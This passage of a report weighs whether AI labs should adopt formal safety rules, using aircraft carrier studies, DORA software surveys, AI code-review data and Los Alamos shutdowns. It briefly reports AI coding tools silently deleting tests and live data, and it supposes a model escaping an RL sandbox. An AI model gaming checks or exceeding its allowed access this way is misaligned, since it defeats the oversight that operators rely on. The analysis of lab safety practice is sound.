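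The design of a lab's rules matters as well as their number. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) tried to explain why some studies find that formal rules stifle and demotivate people, while others find that rules make work clearer and less stressful. They distinguished coercive rules, which managers use to extract effort and obedience, from enabling rules, which help people do their jobs well. An enabling procedure lets users see the reason for each step and how their work fits into the whole. It also lets them repair the procedure when it fails and depart from it to some extent when the situation requires it.

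If the researchers who launch large RL runs helped write the launch checklist, can see which past mistake each line is meant to prevent, and can get a bad line changed within a day, they have reasons to use it carefully. If the checklist comes from another department and nobody can say who could change it, they will probably look for ways around it. The Navy's procedures don't fit either case neatly, since sailors may not improvise but do learn the reasons for the steps.

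Adler later qualified the distinction, arguing in 2012 that employees typically experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at the same time, even when it obviously helps them. If he is right, researchers will complain even about good rules, so a lab can't judge a rule by their complaints. It would learn more by checking whether the rule has ever changed what anyone did.

### Strict rules at high speed

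The best evidence that formality and speed can go together comes from aircraft carriers. In 1984, three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what became known as high-reliability organizations, which did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot in the group, arranged for the three to go to sea on two US Navy carriers.

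*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that much of an aircraft carrier ran on a constant series of formal orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected, but flight operations didn't. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, and a superior stepped in only when they reached an impasse. Events on the flight deck moved too fast for appeals up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there had the authority and the duty to halt flying if he saw a danger. Nobody would punish him for being wrong, and his superiors often congratulated him in public when he was right.

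The same crews were extremely formal about landings. A carrier stops a landing aircraft with cables attached to four braking engines, which separate teams set by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. Crew members repeated the settings aloud in two other places on the ship, and as many as a dozen people might be listening on the communications network. On a busy day, the crews made between 600 and 1,000 settings. The carrier Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. That meant about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft because of a wrong one. Experienced crew members estimated six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. Nobody had documented the mistakes that the crews caught in time, so the researchers couldn't tell how often the checks had been necessary.

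Most of this checking added almost no delay because it happened alongside the work. The listeners followed each landing and spoke up when something differed from what they expected, but they didn't have to approve it. An AI lab could launch large runs the same way, with a second engineer who follows the configuration live and can stop the launch, so that no request waits in a queue. The carriers also kept some spare capacity. Rochlin and colleagues describe units that normally ran below their limits so that they could take over from one another when one was in trouble. The idle reviewer in the queueing example serves a similar purpose.

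La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the idea further in a 1991 article, which described organizations that switch between patterns of authority as conditions change. In routine periods, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the pace rises, authority shifts to the people with the relevant skill, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone takes up a role they have rehearsed. This partly answers Perrow, because an organization that can't be centralized and decentralized at the same moment may still be able to alternate. A lab might do the same by letting researchers organize themselves on ordinary days and drilling a fixed response to a security breach.

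The carriers also maintained their standards despite rapid turnover. Half of a ship's officers left each year, and nearly the whole crew changed every 40 months. This is encouraging for AI labs that are hiring fast, but carriers had long-serving petty officers to teach newcomers and spent months training before each deployment. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. A lab that competes for customers all year has no comparable training period.

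The carrier studies warrant caution. The researchers chose organizations that already appeared to be succeeding, so they couldn't show that less successful ones lacked the same habits. They were also guests of the Navy, and published the 1987 article in a naval journal. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered particular units, which may not have represented the larger organizations around them. The team's flight-deck observations may not apply to navigation or supply on the same ship, let alone the Navy as a whole.

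### Repeated landings and new experiments

Cross-checking on an aircraft carrier depends on repetition. The crew lands aircraft thousands of times in a deployment, so a listener knows what the right setting would be and can react to a wrong one. An AI researcher may never run the same experiment twice, and nobody listening to the launch of a new kind of training run has the same sense of how it should go. Cross-checking would catch a mistyped destination for the model's weights but might well miss a scoring rule with unexpected consequences.

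The Navy's record is less comforting when it has had to learn new ways of flying. After 1946, it replaced propeller aircraft with jets and straight flight decks with angled ones, and crews had to relearn how to launch, land, fuel and park the aircraft. According to Rochlin and colleagues, no books explained how to fit the new equipment into existing routines, and crews learned it on the job. Navy figures reported by Flight Safety Australia show 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954, in the middle of this change, and seven in 2015. The Navy had far more aircraft in 1954, so the accident rate fell by less than those totals suggest. Even so, the safety of the 1980s came after decades of serious mistakes, and Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors". An AI lab may not be able to withstand that many serious mistakes while it develops its own guidelines.

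Two of the crews' practices would still be useful for unfamiliar work. Their written rules mostly prohibited actions known to end badly and gave little guidance on the best way to do the job. A lab could set similar limits on an experiment whose result nobody can predict, such as forbidding any connection to the internet. Crews also built up to difficult operations gradually. A ship coming out of the yard spent weeks handling single aircraft before the deck became crowded. Similarly, a lab could give a new model access to one internal system before giving it ten, although a model that behaves well with limited access may behave differently with more.

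People who work on AI safety have argued for several years about whether AI companies should try to become high-reliability organizations. The case for trying starts from a common plan, in which a lab builds more capable models in stages and checks at each stage whether the next one is safe to run. The plan only works if the lab is prepared to stop, which is hard because employees who disagree with a pause can leave for a competitor, and managers feel pressure to find work for the teams that are waiting. People at the lab would have to see readiness to stop as part of their jobs well before the dangerous stage. As a rough guide to how long that takes, one hospital group in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of sustained effort by management, though the report was vague about what it counted.

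The skeptics reply that aviation and medicine are well-understood fields where a checklist is usually worth the effort, and that AI research mostly isn't like that. They would keep a few practices, such as reporting mistakes without blame and training junior staff to challenge a senior colleague who is making one. Others suggest imitating companies that design computer chips and self-driving cars, which make something new each time and can lose enormous sums if it fails. These companies often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find as many important faults as possible. Developers of self-driving cars also start with particular areas and weather conditions, and add more as evidence accumulates. These companies seem closer to AI research than aviation does, though chip designers can specify what a chip should do much more fully than AI researchers can specify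 what a model should do.

Kroll and colleagues are less convinced that AI is too new for old lessons. They point out that ordinary hardware and software also surprise their makers, and that many disasters came from known risks that people failed to act on. But their argument is about AI systems in use, so it applies more directly to internal deployment than to a researcher's tenth experiment of the day. They also warn against treating a safety culture as something managers can install. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both of the older schools, arguing that the high-reliability researchers oversimplify the problems of building and running complex systems and that Perrow is too pessimistic about solving them.

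The skeptics have the stronger case on experiments, which labs rarely repeat. Their objection is much weaker for steps that a lab repeats with every model, such as copying weights or granting access to internal systems, because the lab gets regular practice and could improve its checklist each time.

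## Do approvals slow software teams, and do they prevent failures?

Software companies release code much more often than AI labs copy model weights or start large training runs, so they have more practice deciding who should approve a change. Much of the evidence on how they decide comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research program that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps is an approach in which the people who write software work closely with those who run it. By 2019, more than 31,000 people in the industry had answered DORA's surveys.

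### Approval by outsiders

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on a survey that asked almost 1,000 people about four measures for the main application they worked on. Deployment frequency is how often the team releases code to users. Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach live use. The change failure rate is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need fixing, and recovery time is how long the team usually takes to restore service.

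DORA sorted the respondents into four groups by their answers. The elite group, 20 percent of the total, typically released code several times a day, had a lead time of less than a day, and recovered from failures within an hour. The low group, 12 percent, released code between once a month and once every six months, and typically took more than a week to recover. The low group reported that 46 to 60 percent of its changes failed, compared with at most 15 percent in the elite group. DORA concluded that teams don't have to give up stability to gain speed.

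In the 2019 survey, respondents were also 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change failure rate. It also reported that its data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which results in more failures. An AI researcher might bundle changes in the same way if every run needed a signature.

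Even with the figure of 2.6, most respondents with outside approval were not in the low group. Only 12 percent of all respondents were in that group, so at most about 31 percent of those with outside approval can have been. Some of the trouble may also come from confusion about the process rather than from the approval itself. Respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved, and were confident of getting through them in good time, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. An AI lab could make its process clearer without removing any approvals.

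### Why the survey can't settle the matter

DORA advised organizations to move away from outside approval, and warned that adding more of it after a bad release would make things worse. This advice assumes that approvals cause poor performance, but the survey asked people about their teams only once, and DORA's statistical model relies on correlations. A company that has just had three bad outages may set up an approval board because of them. Large companies are also more likely to have both a board and an old, tangled codebase that is slow to change regardless of who approves the changes. DORA checked for effects of industry and company size, and found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, but it didn't compare teams whose software was equally dangerous to change.

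That gap matters most for the finding on failures. Suppose 20 percent of changes at a bank would fail without review, compared with 10 percent at a photo app company that has no review board. If the bank's board catches half of its bad changes, both companies have a 10 percent failure rate. A survey would show no association between boards and failures, even though the bank's board prevents one failure for every ten changes.

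The survey also measured failure rates coarsely. Respondents chose from bands, and the lowest was 0 to 15 percent, so a board that cut the failure rate from 14 percent to 2 percent would not have changed anyone's answer. The measure also counts every failure equally. If a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail, one of those failures might leak the whole customer database. A board that prevented only that leak would reduce the failure rate from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, a change that a survey of this kind would not detect.

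Finally, each respondent reported both the approval process and the team's performance, so someone frustrated with the approval board may have described both too negatively. DORA recruited respondents through its own contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps, a movement whose followers tend to dislike such boards.

The case that approvals slow teams down is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the survey. If a board meets every Thursday, a change that is ready on Friday waits six days, which count as lead time by definition. But a slow team wouldn't necessarily become fast if it abolished the board.

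### What fast teams do instead

DORA recommended replacing outside approval with peer review and automated checks. Many fast teams also release changes gradually and make them easy to reverse. These methods catch different mistakes, and each depends on an assumption about how software fails.

Suppose an online shop changes how its checkout page calculates discounts. In peer review, another programmer on the team reads the change before it joins the main codebase. She might notice that it applies a discount twice, or that the programmer who wrote it misunderstood what the shop wanted. Peer review also ensures that nobody approves their own work, which rules for payment cards and US government systems often require. But it can miss a mistake that isn't visible in the code, or one that the reviewer overlooks because she and the programmer who wrote the change have the same background.

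Automated tests run the new code on examples with known answers, such as a $50 basket with a 10 percent discount, which should come to $45. Within minutes, they are very good at catching changes that break working features. They can only catch failures that someone thought of in advance, and they only help if they stay intact. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the software author Gene Kim writes that he has seen AI coding tools silently delete tests.

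An automated check can also enforce a limit that colleagues can't waive. DORA gives the example of blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold, even if a peer has approved it. An AI lab could enforce a ban on internet connections the same way. Such a rule is as strict as any in the Navy, but a researcher whose run complies doesn't have to wait.

With gradual release, the shop might send 1 percent of its customers to the new checkout and watch for errors before sending the rest. If the shop has a million checkouts a day, 10,000 of them use the new code on the first day. A fault that affects one checkout in 1,000 will show up about ten times that day, instead of 1,000 times under a full release. But a fault that affects one checkout in a million has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing, so the shop will probably release the new code to everyone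 without noticing the fault. Gradual release therefore works well against frequent faults that each do a little harm, but much less well against a rare fault that does great harm the first time it occurs.

The last method is to put the old code back. A team that can do this in five minutes can risk letting some bad changes through, because each one does harm only briefly. This assumes that someone notices the failure quickly and that restoring the old code also repairs the damage. If the new checkout has charged customers twice, the shop still has to find and refund them.

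### When AI writes more of the code

DORA's recent surveys suggest that AI coding tools have made it harder to keep both speed and stability. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput, its combined measure of speed, and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses to DORA's survey that June and July, found that throughput now rose with AI adoption. Instability, which combines the change failure rate with the share of releases a team had to make because of an incident, still rose too. DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed had improved first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster.

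These results have the same weaknesses as the 2019 results, and they describe an earlier kind of AI use. In the 2025 survey, 61 percent of respondents had never used AI agents that work in the background and make changes without direct oversight. A year later, frontier labs were using such agents heavily.

DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. In its sample calculation, the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. InfoQ (2026) makes clear that this rise is an assumption, so it isn't evidence that failures have increased. The guide also warns that faster coding can overwhelm manual review.

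*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged into the main codebase. The researchers examined the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 percent of the pull requests.

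| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

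The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time to review properly, though some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading.

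Careful review also became slower, as expected from the queue arithmetic. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered sooner because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 percent.

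The human reviews the company lost may have been useful, because AI reviewers took over much of the work in the same months and may have caught what people would have caught. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Programmers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so counting reversals misses problems nobody has noticed. Review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, and a company could be losing that knowledge long before anything broke.

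Public code is also getting less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organizations with AI projects, and reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. AI labs keep their most important code private, so these findings don't show how carefully the labs review changes to a training run.

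### Which of a lab's failures can it reverse?

The software evidence applies most directly to the large part of an AI lab's work that is ordinary programming. If a researcher breaks an internal tool or a small experiment, she can restore the old version within minutes. Waiting for a manager's approval would slow her down, and there is little sign that it would prevent many failures. Peer review and automated tests seem sufficient if reviewers still have time to read the changes.

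Large training runs are a harder case. If a programming error enters a run on day three and nobody notices until day 20, engineers can fix the code and go back to a checkpoint from before the error, but the lab loses 17 days of work on thousands of chips and must pay to redo it. A few hours of extra review before launch is a small delay by comparison, so it can be worthwhile even when an error would endanger nobody outside the lab.

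Some failures are reversible in principle but hard to trace. Suppose a lab uses a model to write practice problems for training the next one, then discovers that the first model was subtly flawed. It can withdraw the model in minutes, but to remove the flawed problems it needs records of where they went, and it may have to retrain every model that learned from them. A safety test that wrongly passes a model is worse in one respect, because a pass gives nobody a reason to look for a mistake. When a software team breaks its checkout, customers complain, so the team knows to restore the old version.

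The methods fast software teams rely on are least helpful against failures a lab can't undo, such as stolen weights or harm to outside computers. Releasing weights to 1 percent of users first would achieve nothing, since one recipient can copy them for everybody else. Gradually increasing the number of RL attempts would reveal a common way out of the sandbox, but probably not one the model finds once in a million attempts. The DORA result on outside approval is a poor guide for these operations because the survey combines a handful of disasters with thousands of small faults.

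Ordinary software has irreversible failures too, and teams have learned to make some of them reversible. Kim mentions AI tools that deleted live data, which is catastrophic only if the company has no backups. A lab can likewise copy its internal systems before giving a model access to them, or issue passwords that expire within the hour. Each precaution leaves fewer operations for which the lab must rely on prior approval.

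## What happened when research laboratories came under nuclear-style rules?

Since 1990, the US Department of Energy has applied rules much like the Navy's to nuclear facilities at its research laboratories. Accidents there can kill people, so these laboratories are a closer match for an AI lab's most dangerous work than software companies are. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has had two long shutdowns, and approvals and audits at the laboratories have drawn complaints for years.

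### How the rules reached the laboratories

The Department of Energy adopted conduct of operations after serious trouble at its weapons plants. In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, to investigate suspected environmental crimes. James Watkins, then Secretary of Energy, was a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover. In July 1990, the department issued the new rules as Order 5480.19, *Conduct of Operations Requirements for DOE Facilities* (1990). An amended version (Department of Energy, 2001) required operators to have procedures controlling their work. It also required a graded approach, meaning that the strictness of the rules should match the hazard.

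The department replaced that order with Order 422.1 in 2010 and issued a shorter version in August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) is about seven pages long and has 14 elements, most of which a submarine crew would recognize. Operators must communicate unambiguously, keep logs at key positions, and pass on accurate information when a shift ends. Anyone who corrects a log entry must leave the original readable. For critical equipment, a second qualified person checks the settings separately or, where the site allows it, watches while the first person makes them. The order states what each site's practices must achieve, and the site writes them itself.

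The order automatically covers nuclear facilities in Hazard Categories 1 to 3. An accident could do significant harm beyond the site in Category 1, across the site in Category 2, and only close to the work in Category 3. For other facilities, the responsible program office decides whether the order applies. The earlier version, the Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2010), was more specific. It covered facilities working with lasers, accelerators, explosives or biological hazards only if department managers designated them after considering the hazards and the effects of a mishap or disruption.

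The 2010 version also allowed exceptions within the facilities it covered. Each operator had to list every requirement, along with either the document that implemented it or a reason for leaving it out. A laboratory that never worked in shifts, for example, could explain why it had no handover procedure. The department approved the list and reviewed it at least every three years.

This flexibility was partly a response to the rules' origins. The Department of Energy's *Application of the Graded Approach*, part of its guidance on safety analysis, says the full program was first developed for reactors and treats it as more important in more complex facilities. The department lists review criteria it has written for conduct of operations at a research reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at waste facilities.

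A facility not covered by the order may still have strict rules of another kind. Forde and Stirrup's guide for the department's contractors, *Management and Control of Less Than Hazard Category-3 Nuclear (Radiological), Non-Nuclear*, describes detailed safety-analysis requirements for accelerators as well as for the three nuclear categories. Lower-hazard facilities have more freedom in how they analyze and control their risks.

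### Los Alamos stops work in 2004

By 2004, conduct of operations had been department policy for 14 years, but Los Alamos was still struggling to get its staff to follow procedures. The most detailed account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Laboratory officials told the auditors that employees knew the rules but had long considered many of the precautions cumbersome and unnecessary. A 2001 internal report had found that staff saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science.

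On July 7, 2004, the laboratory reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16, the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except activities designated critical.

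Nanos was also reacting to a worse record over the previous year. The laboratory had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Two employees had been contaminated with plutonium during a routine inventory, and workers narrowly escaped death when a crane hit an overhead power line. The federal official overseeing the site had discussed shutting down one facility at a time, but he and the laboratory's managers hadn't agreed on a plan before July.

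Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. Riskier activities needed more review before they could restart.

| Risk level | Activities | Main steps before restart | Share approved to restart |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Low, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | Meetings between supervisors and employees, reading and training, approval by an associate director | 75% by July 31; all by August 18 |
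| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | Self-assessment, review board, approval by the laboratory director and the federal site manager | 83% by October 25; all by December 16 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | The same steps as for moderate risk, plus an independent review of the facility | 21% by October 25; 47% by December 16; 78% by February 3 |

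The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, after more than ten months. Some critical activities had continued throughout under special oversight. Managers allowed the laboratory to ship a nuclear fuel test assembly to France, for example, because officials estimated that missing the shipment would delay a project by several years and cost another $1 billion.

The two missing disks had never existed. They had been assigned inventory numbers but never made, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. One of the simplest formal practices, signing to confirm that a check was done, had failed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory fired two people who had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory acknowledged that an honest sheet might have resolved the mystery quickly.

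The laboratory had reasons to stop besides the disks. The student's eye injury was permanent, and laboratory teams found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns during the stand-down. They judged 430 of these serious enough to fix before work restarted.

### What the stand-down cost

The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million. Its federal overseer, the National Nuclear Security Administration, estimated that it could be as high as $370 million. The laboratory spent about $2 billion in fiscal year 2004, so the lower estimate is about 6 percent of that year's spending and the higher one is more than 18 percent.

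Most of the gap came from how the two organizations counted people who had resumed some of their work. Suppose a unit's labor cost $10,000 a day, and it had restarted the low-risk work that normally took 40 percent of its time. The laboratory would count the remaining 60 percent, or $6,000, as a cost of the stand-down. The federal estimate would count the full $10,000 every day until all the unit's work had restarted. It also included much more of the laboratory's administrative costs.

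GAO accepted neither figure, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how employees spent their time. Reconstructing the records from October onward would have taken more than 16,000 staff hours. During the stand-down, the watchdog group POGO claimed the government had already paid well over $500 million for work not performed. That figure seems too high because it exceeds the official upper limit for the whole ten months.

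The effect on research is harder to judge than the financial cost. Managers reported that almost all the major programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and that the nuclear weapons programs had changed only one major delivery date. The weapons programs met their other dates partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyze results. A program to refurbish the Navy's W76 warhead finished its final design review three months late but kept its 2007 production date. The team would have had little time to change the design or run another test after a surprising result, but the results matched the scientists' models, so the lost time did less harm than it might have. An AI lab could also keep its release dates by cutting tests and analysis, so the dates alone might not reveal the harm to its research.

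The damage extended beyond Los Alamos. Sandia National Laboratories couldn't build 300 planned weapon components because it depended on parts from Los Alamos. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent some inspectors into the field without the training they would have received at Los Alamos. Los Alamos also flew visiting scientists home from its magnet facility. The facility's users lost at least 135 magnet-days of research, counting one for each day a magnet was unavailable.

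Basic research suffered least, according to GAO, partly because it had few critical deadlines. Some scientists wrote papers or worked through a backlog of low-risk projects while they waited. But a missed deadline is easier to record than an experiment nobody tried, so the official account may understate the loss to exploratory research.

The stand-down probably didn't change behavior quickly. GAO counted at least three further serious incidents after it began in which people hadn't followed procedures. In one, an employee inhaled acid fumes and went to the hospital but didn't report it for seven weeks. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes another security breach in 2006, when a contract worker unlawfully removed classified information. The stand-down may have prevented some incidents, but these cases show that months of meetings and training hadn't fixed the problem.

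The University of California managed Los Alamos alone from the 1940s until June 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over. GAO notes that the department had decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition, so the stand-down didn't cause that decision.

### The plutonium facility stops in 2013

The second shutdown was narrower but lasted much longer. It concerned criticality, the danger that too much plutonium in one place will start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. Workers prevent this by following limits on the amount of plutonium they put together, its shape, and its distance from other material. In August 2011, technicians at the Los Alamos plutonium facility broke these limits by placing eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, but no chain reaction started.

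The facility's safeguards had also weakened in more ordinary ways. The laboratory had lost many of its criticality specialists, some written procedures left out limits that workers needed, and some of the analyses behind those limits were inadequate. In June 2013, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the facility's main programmatic work.

As in 2004, lower-risk work restarted first. More dangerous operations waited while specialists redid the analyses, staff corrected the procedures, and reviewers checked that crews could follow them. For the most hazardous work, federal reviewers did their own check after the laboratory's. Restoring most of the facility's work took more than three years.

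The shortage of specialists helps explain why recovery was so slow. A laboratory can rewrite a procedure in a few weeks, but training an experienced criticality engineer takes longer, and the few who remain must both repair the old analyses and support new work. An AI lab could face a similar delay if the people who understood its containment systems left. It would still have their written procedures, but nobody could tell whether those procedures suited the next model.

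### Routine formality and catching up

The two shutdowns are weak evidence that formality makes research slow, because they mostly reflect the cost of restoring it after years of neglect. Some of the 3,400 concerns at Los Alamos would have cost money to fix whenever the laboratory found them. Stopping everything at once added to the expense, because low-risk offices had to stop along with dangerous facilities and the 15 members of the review board spent at least four months on restarts.

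Stopping work cost the department's other sites less that summer. On July 23, 2004, the Deputy Secretary of Energy ordered every site using the most sensitive classified disks to suspend that work until it had counted the disks and made sure they were secure. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks. Excluding Los Alamos, they reported a combined cost of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Lawrence Livermore, another large weapons laboratory. The comparison with Los Alamos is imperfect because these sites stopped only their work with disks and mostly estimated their own costs. Still, it suggests that counting the disks was a small job at a site whose records were in reasonable order.

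Routine formality might have cost less than the stand-down, but neither estimate measured the everyday cost of formality. If it had added 1 percent to the laboratory's spending, or $20 million a year, six years of it would have cost no more than even the lower estimate for the stand-down. At 10 percent, or $200 million a year, it would have exceeded that estimate within eight months. Los Alamos might also have had a shutdown even with routine formality. The financial case for routine formality is therefore plausible but unproven, and it leaves out the value of preventing injuries.

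The same caution applies to the AI labs' pauses in 2026. A pause after an incident includes both overdue repairs and waiting, so its length is a poor guide to how much careful work would slow a lab on an ordinary day.

### Complaints about everyday oversight

The laboratories have also complained about supervision in normal times. Congress asked for an independent review of how the department managed them. The appendices to the resulting report, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), list the laboratory directors' complaints and the department's responses. The directors objected to a "proliferation" of approvals, often introduced after minor, isolated problems. They wanted to need the department's approval only for business decisions with very high value and high risk.

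The directors complained about approvals for foreign travel, salaries, purchases and research agreements with outside partners, which had little to do with how people handled dangerous equipment. Their complaints are strong evidence that scientists can resent administrative controls, but they reveal little about the burden of keeping logs or checking valve positions. They also give only the directors' side and don't measure how much research the controls prevented.

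In one complaint that did concern safety, the directors expected a draft incident-reporting rule to at least triple the number of reports at many laboratories without teaching anyone much. They also feared it would make staff less open about problems. The department issued a revised order in August 2011.

The directors also complained that contractors had an incentive to adopt excessive controls. A contractor could charge the government for an expensive accounting system that almost never made mistakes, but if it chose a cheaper system with an ordinary error rate, it might have to pay for the errors itself. Controls can multiply this way even when everyone involved is acting sensibly. A reviewer at an AI lab would have a similar incentive if managers blamed her for every bad run she approved but never for a good experiment she delayed.

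The department removed some of these controls. It raised the threshold, from $50,000 to $500,000, above which laboratories had to account for equipment and buildings as long-term assets, and it gave them more authority over foreign travel. It didn't accept every request. For example, the directors wanted to raise the threshold for major items of equipment from $2 million to $10 million, but both sides agreed to leave it unchanged for now.

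A national commission on the laboratories raised a problem that bears more directly on AI labs, the "spillover of nuclear requirements to non-nuclear operations," which its second volume lists among the features of burdensome rules (Glauthier, Cohon et al., 2015). The commission also criticized requirements for being overly prescriptive, redundant or outdated, and devoted a chapter to why earlier reviews had changed so little.

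As written, the conduct of operations order applied automatically only to the three nuclear hazard categories. The commission's criticism covers contract requirements generally, so it doesn't show how often this order was applied to other work. But it is evidence against assuming that strict rules written for dangerous work will be applied only there. Managers who oversee both dangerous and less dangerous work may find one set of rules simpler, and a manager who applies too many rules is less likely to be blamed after an accident than one who applies too few.

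### Dangerous work at quiet times

Loosely supervised research has its own problems. In May 2023, the department's Office of Science, which oversees ten national laboratories, changed its rules after recent incidents. The laboratories had sometimes scheduled their most hazardous work for nights, weekends and holidays to interrupt less research. Fontaine (2023), in *Guidance on Conduct of High Risk/High Hazard Work and Peer Review*, pointed out that the fewest people were available at those times to supervise the work or respond to an accident.

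Fontaine, the office's deputy director for operations, told the laboratories to do high-risk work only when they had the same support as on a normal midweek day shift. They could reschedule the work or bring in the necessary staff. He made an exception for emergencies and deliberately left each site to judge which activities counted as high risk.

The rule has a drawback, because the laboratories had chosen those hours to protect research time. But it requires no extra approval and doesn't affect most experiments. An AI lab could adopt a version of it by not starting a large RL run with access to outside systems on a Friday night unless the people who could investigate and contain a problem were on duty all weekend.

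Fontaine also started a peer review program in which experienced staff from the laboratories examine work that seems to be going well. The first round covered the control of high-hazard energy. Reviewers may suggest improvements and share lessons, but they may not issue formal "findings" as a compliance inspector would. This gives staff less reason to hide problems. It also makes the reviews easier to ignore, because managers at each laboratory and its federal site office decide what to do about the suggestions.

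### A faster route for new reactors

The Department of Energy has tried to speed up the approval of new reactors. A 2025 presidential order required it to make qualified test reactors operational within two years of a substantially complete application. The order also set a goal of starting at least three reactors outside the national laboratories by July 4, 2026. The department's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1271-2025) sets out a faster process for facilities that its Office of Nuclear Energy authorizes.

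A company using this route first negotiates with the department over which requirements apply. It may propose alternatives to the department's usual standards, and officials must decide on an exemption within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete request. The process removes some steps that used to come before the preliminary safety analysis. The department encourages independent design reviews but doesn't require the company to arrange them. Naval Reactors is exempt and still sets its own requirements.

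These changes mostly speed up design and authorization. Before operating the reactor, the company must still finish its operating procedures and training and get approval for its final safety analysis and operating limits. It then has to pass a single readiness review and get approval to start up before it can bring in more than a small quantity of nuclear material. For a new reactor, the Secretary of Energy gives the startup approval personally, somewhat as Rickover once did for a new ship. A company can therefore negotiate over the design rules for months, but it still can't take the dangerous step until it meets these requirements.

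The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026) also lets facilities use alternatives to its listed technical standards if the official who approves their safety analysis agrees. This could help designers whose reactors don't fit rules written for older types, but it makes safety depend more on the judgment of those officials.

Safety advocates, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, have objected to the wider push for faster reactor approvals because they think it weakens independent oversight. Congress acted on a similar concern in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Under the new route, the department is again trying to get reactors built quickly while deciding whether they are safe enough to run. A deadline for exemption requests can save months of pointless waiting, but a public target for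 starting reactors puts pressure on reviewers who may need to refuse approval.

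## Can formality be confined to a few high-consequence operations?

A lab that wants strict rules for only a few operations has to decide where the rules stop, or they may spread as nuclear requirements did at the national laboratories. Submarine yards, research reactors and biology laboratories each limit the reach of their strict rules in a different way, and an AI lab would need to borrow something from each.

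### SUBSAFE's boundary

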